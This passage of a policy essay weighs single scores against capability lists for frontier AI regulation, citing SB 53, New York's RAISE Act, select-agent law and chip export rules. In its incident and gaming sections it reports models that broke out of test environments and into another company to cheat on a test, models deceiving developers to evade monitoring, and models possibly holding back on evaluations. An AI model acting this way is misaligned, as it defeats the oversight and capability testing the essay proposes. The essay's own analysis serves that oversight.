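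The standards are due by 31 January 2027. The White House describes them as "minimum internal standards for internal controls" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each company could apparently meet that deadline with its own document, since the published commitments contain no common tests or capability levels. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit or what independence requires, so two companies could fulfil it with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. If auditors had to report which entries of a public list they had examined and which they had omitted, readers could at least see if one audit had covered twenty capabilities and another four.

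A list also works better than a general index for deciding when to require stronger safeguards, because a safeguard has to match a capability. Screening users who ask about viruses doesn't stop a model from breaking out of a test. A rule requiring "stronger safeguards above 170" on a general index would leave developers to guess which safeguards to add, and would burden even a developer who had filtered out the dangerous material. Setting a separate level for each capability on the list avoids both problems.

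Developers can still use a single number to decide when to test again. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment when "effective compute", which accounts for better training methods as well as more computing power, had grown fourfold. A single number works well here because a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary testing.

### Which incidents developers report

SB 53 has four types of reportable incident. The first three are unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

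The first type is narrow enough that it wouldn't apply if spies stole a frontier model's weights but nobody had yet been harmed. According to the Assembly analysis, legislators had limited certain types of incident to those that result in harm.

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 also fits badly. It injured nobody, so only the fourth type could cover it. The models broke into another company to cheat on a test, and lawyers could argue about whether they were deceiving their own developer and whether they materially increased catastrophic risk. The same questions arise in four cases Mascellino mentions, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Reports like these are among the best evidence an overseer can get about what models can do, so an incident rule shouldn't depend on whether anyone got hurt.

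The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about all instances in which models breached containment, and that its panel of independent experts contributed questions. A public list could turn this request into a standing rule that developers report any incident in which a model shows a listed capability outside its intended limits, and any serious incident that fits no entry.

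Shared identifiers would also help officials combine reports. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. A developer may therefore report the same event to two agencies on different days and describe it differently. From 2027, California will publish anonymised, aggregated figures each year, and without common labels nobody will be able to tell how many of its incidents New York has also counted.

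### Comparing models and informing the public

A single score is clearly better than a list for comparisons over time, because splitting or merging a list's entries breaks the continuity of their figures. A legislator worried about hacking, for example, can follow the cyber index.

The public needs both forms. Most people won't read thirty results, but a hospital can't learn from a single number that a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in the hospital's software. A release notice could include both in a few lines, much as a CVSS score comes with its vector. It could begin with the general score and its date, then name the listed capabilities on which the model has reached a new level or the tester "cannot rule out" that it has.

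SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact these for trade secrets, security or public safety, but must generally describe the kind of material they removed and why. The federal government publishes less. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group opposed to much of the administration's policy, argues that President Trump has taken control of the release of frontier models "in near-total secrecy", and that this secrecy extends to the standards models must meet. If the government does hold models back, it could name the entries on the list that worried it without revealing any test questions.

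| Decision | Better form | Main reason | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers the law covers | Scalar, with a list for exceptions | Developers can work it out before training; regulators can add specialised models | EU: 10^25, plus designation. California: 10^26 only |
| Which tests it requires | List | A number doesn't indicate what to test | Laws name broad risks; developers choose most tests |
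| When safeguards must rise | List with levels; a scalar prompts new tests | Safeguards have to match the capability | Developers set their own levels |
| Which incidents developers report | List, with an open category | Officials need to combine reports and notice surprises | State laws depend mostly on harm |
| How models compare over time | Scalar, by subject where possible | Its scale survives changes to the list | No legal measure; private groups publish indexes |
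| What the public is told | Both | A score is easy to follow, and a short profile explains the danger | Summaries from developers; little from the US government |

### Fixed version or latest version

Lawmakers who want the list to determine which tests a law requires can cite a fixed version. They then know exactly what the law will require, but the requirement goes out of date. Some American workplace-safety rules still cite industry standards from the 1960s, and a capability list would become outdated far more quickly. A law that cited the December 2023 version would now be three years behind.

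Citing "the latest version" keeps the duty current but lets the maintainers change it. Five members of the unelected nine-member panel proposed earlier could create a legal obligation for every frontier developer. Courts in some American states have treated such arrangements as an unconstitutional transfer of lawmaking power to a private body. Federal agencies mostly can't cite the list this way, because the Office of the Federal Register limits a citation to the edition it approved.

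Automatic updates are easier to defend when the overseer maintains the list. In 2021 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the flaws listed in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities by set dates, including flaws it added later. Each addition needed evidence that attackers were using the flaw and a clear way to fix it, which limited what CISA could add unexpectedly. The capability list would have an independent host and rest on much less certain evidence.

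California's SB 53 offers a useful model for a compromise. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as California's, and developers can then comply with it instead. The office must revoke the designation if the document stops meeting SB 53's conditions. New York's new oversight office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk.

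A law could treat the capability list similarly. It would state the kinds of severe harm that concern the legislature and require a regulator to adopt a numbered version of the list. After each half-yearly release, the regulator would have 90 days to adopt the changes or publish its reasons for rejecting them. It could give an urgent entry legal force immediately, but the resulting duty would expire after a year unless the regulator confirmed the entry through the ordinary process. The panel would keep control of the definitions, and an accountable official would decide which of them had legal force.

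The list could also have some legal effect without a new law. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If a standards body adopted the list, each large developer in California would probably have to address it in its framework, even if only to explain why it tested for something else.

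Whichever method lawmakers choose, the cited text should be free to read. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission should have granted access to four technical standards, mostly on toy safety, because they formed part of EU law. If the legal version of the list cost several hundred euros, it would be of little use to the small developers and outside researchers who most need it.

### The precedent of select agents

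American biosecurity law has relied on a list of this kind for almost thirty years. In 1995 a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and the next year Congress passed a law to control transfers of dangerous pathogens and toxins, which it called "select agents". After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the controls to anyone who possessed these agents. Laboratories that work with a listed agent have to register, and their staff go through federal security checks.

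Congress wrote the criteria, such as how contagious an agent is and whether treatments exist, but left the list to the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture. The departments must review the list at least every two years and can remove agents from it. A rule that took effect in January 2025 removed several species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock.

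A review every two years hasn't always produced timely changes. The virus that causes SARS spread around the world in 2003, and laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught it in separate accidents over the following months. The health department proposed adding it to the list in 2009 and did so in 2012, nine years after the outbreak. A review cycle requires officials to look at the list but not to finish a new rule, and because SARS had stopped spreading, there was little pressure to hurry.

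Officials can act much faster when they use an interim rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. In October 2005 researchers announced they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, and the government listed the reconstructed virus that same month. It used an interim rule again in 2021 for certain laboratory-made hybrids of the two SARS viruses. These cases are the best argument for giving an AI regulator an emergency procedure, since a model can reach millions of users within a day of its announcement.

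Listing a hazard can make research on it more expensive. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) found that the funding spent per paper on anthrax and Ebola rose two- to fivefold after the stricter laws. Some of that increase may have come from new laboratories that took time to produce results. Even so, when listing automatically brings heavy duties, scientists have good reason to oppose additions and officials have reason to delay them. This supports keeping the decision to add a capability to the list separate from its legal consequences.

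#### Names or sequences

Scientists have also argued about whether to define select agents by name or by genetic sequence. Names are easy to understand, but a laboratory can alter a virus until experts disagree about whether it is still the same one. A more practical problem is that companies that make DNA to order receive sequences with no name attached.

A rule that sets an exact threshold for genetic similarity can still leave it unclear which agents are covered. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to possess smallpox virus without authorisation, and defined the virus to include any derivative with more than 85% of its gene sequence. Two years later the government's biosecurity advisers recommended repealing the provision, because scientists couldn't meaningfully define an agent by sequence similarity alone. Researchers use close relatives of smallpox in vaccine work, and it was unclear which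 of them the 85% threshold might cover.

People really want to control what an organism does, but a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) that nobody could reliably predict an organism's danger from its sequence. The committee suggested using sequences to draw a clearer boundary around agents already on the list. AI has since made sequence rules easier to evade. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign harmful proteins so that their sequences looked different. DNA-screening software missed many of the redesigns, and even after the developers improved it, it missed about 3% of those most likely to work.

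The same choice comes up with AI models. A compute threshold is like the 85% rule, since anyone with the figures can apply it, but it is only loosely related to danger. A heading such as "cyberattacks" is like an organism's name, and experts will disagree about borderline cases. A capability test comes closest to measuring what the overseer cares about. Testing a model's capabilities is also often easier than testing an organism's, because a tester can safely watch a model attack a practice network but can't ethically infect people with a modified virus.

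The select agent rules also use numerical limits, but set them for individual toxins. A laboratory may hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering, but only 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin, which is far more potent. A single limit for all toxins would be too high for botulinum neurotoxin or needlessly strict for ricin. Setting levels within each capability entry likewise avoids applying one threshold to every capability.

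### How developers could game each form

Developers train their models to score high because they want customers. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a popular chatbot ranking, where it came second. The public version ranked far lower. If a law attached burdensome duties to a high score, developers would also have a reason to score low, and could skip benchmarks or make less effort to draw out what the model can do. For a commercial index, the desire for customers would partly offset that incentive, because a company that deliberately scored badly would look worse to buyers. The incentive would remain for a test of weapons knowledge, which few customers care about.

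Thresholds encourage people to stay just below them. In 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on computing performance and on the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia soon offered the A800, a version of its A100 that was legal to sell there because its transfer speed had been cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The government rewrote the rule a year later.

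An AI developer could do the same with compute. Suppose it planned a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cut it to just under 10^26 to avoid SB 53. If better methods halve the compute it needs every eight months, it would recover the lost performance in about two months (8 × log2(1.2)). Few companies would mind that delay. Regulators could reduce the temptation by phasing duties in, for example by requiring a basic report at a third of the threshold, so that crossing the threshold adds fewer new duties.

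Capability levels can also tempt a company not to declare that it has reached one. Williams and Freund report that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy, since reaching a higher threshold would have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause. An outside tester has less reason to understate the result, though one that wants repeat business has some. Letting testers report "cannot rule out" also helps.

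A list also allows box-ticking. A company could run only one easy test for each entry, and its auditor could still accurately report full coverage. Desai warns that readers may mistake a narrow assessment for a general endorsement. Overseers could reserve perhaps a fifth of the testing time in every assessment for open-ended work that the developer hasn't seen in advance. They could also require the report to include the hardest test the model passed and the easiest it failed.

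Using both forms makes it easier to detect some cases where tests understate a model's capabilities. If a model scores 170 on a general index but appears worse at cyber tasks than models that score 150, the overseer should ask why. The developer may have filtered the model's training data, which the developer can document. Otherwise, the most likely explanations are that the testers didn't try hard enough or that the model was holding back.

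### The case for scalars alone

A supporter of scalars could argue that the list isn't worth the trouble. Dangerous capabilities mostly rise with general capability, and nobody knows which one will appear next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, which makes this a poor time to write detailed categories into law. A simple rule could require every strong safeguard for any model above a certain score. It would cover dangers that no panel had thought of, and there would be no definitions for companies to lobby over. If the score came from an index of capabilities, the rule would also keep working as training methods improved, because it would measure what a model could do.

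This argument is strongest for the most capable general-purpose models, where a regulator might reasonably ask for broad precautions whatever the list contains. But it fails for specialised models, and following it would mean requiring safeguards against every capability, even those a developer has worked to remove, which would give developers less reason to remove them.

Bank supervision shows the danger of relying on size alone. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for the strictest supervision of large American banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, mainly because its long-term bonds lost value when interest rates rose and its depositors could withdraw their money all at once. A lower threshold might have brought closer supervision, but supervisors would still have had to examine the bonds and deposits.

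### The case for lists alone

The opposite argument is that lawmakers should regulate only what is dangerous. A model that is good at mathematics and translation but can't help anyone cause severe harm needs no special safeguards. A threshold based on a scalar such as training compute can burden its developer anyway, and may miss a small model trained for hacking. With a good list, the law could apply to any model that reaches a given level on any entry, regardless of compute, and nobody would have to argue about whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26.

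Under a law that relied only on the list, someone would have to test a model before knowing whether the law applied to it. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year that could conceivably have a listed capability, and a team needs a week to test one model against the whole list. Testing them all would take about 20 teams working all year. If a compute threshold cuts the number to 50, one team can do it. A list-only law would be hardest on small companies, which would need biosecurity experts just to show that they were exempt.

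A list-only law would also leave any capability missing from the list unregulated. Until the editors added codebreaking, a developer could release a model that was better at it than any intelligence agency and have no obligations to the regulator. A law with a scalar threshold would at least have required that developer to identify itself, and a regulator that knows who is training the largest models can ask them about capabilities that aren't on the list.
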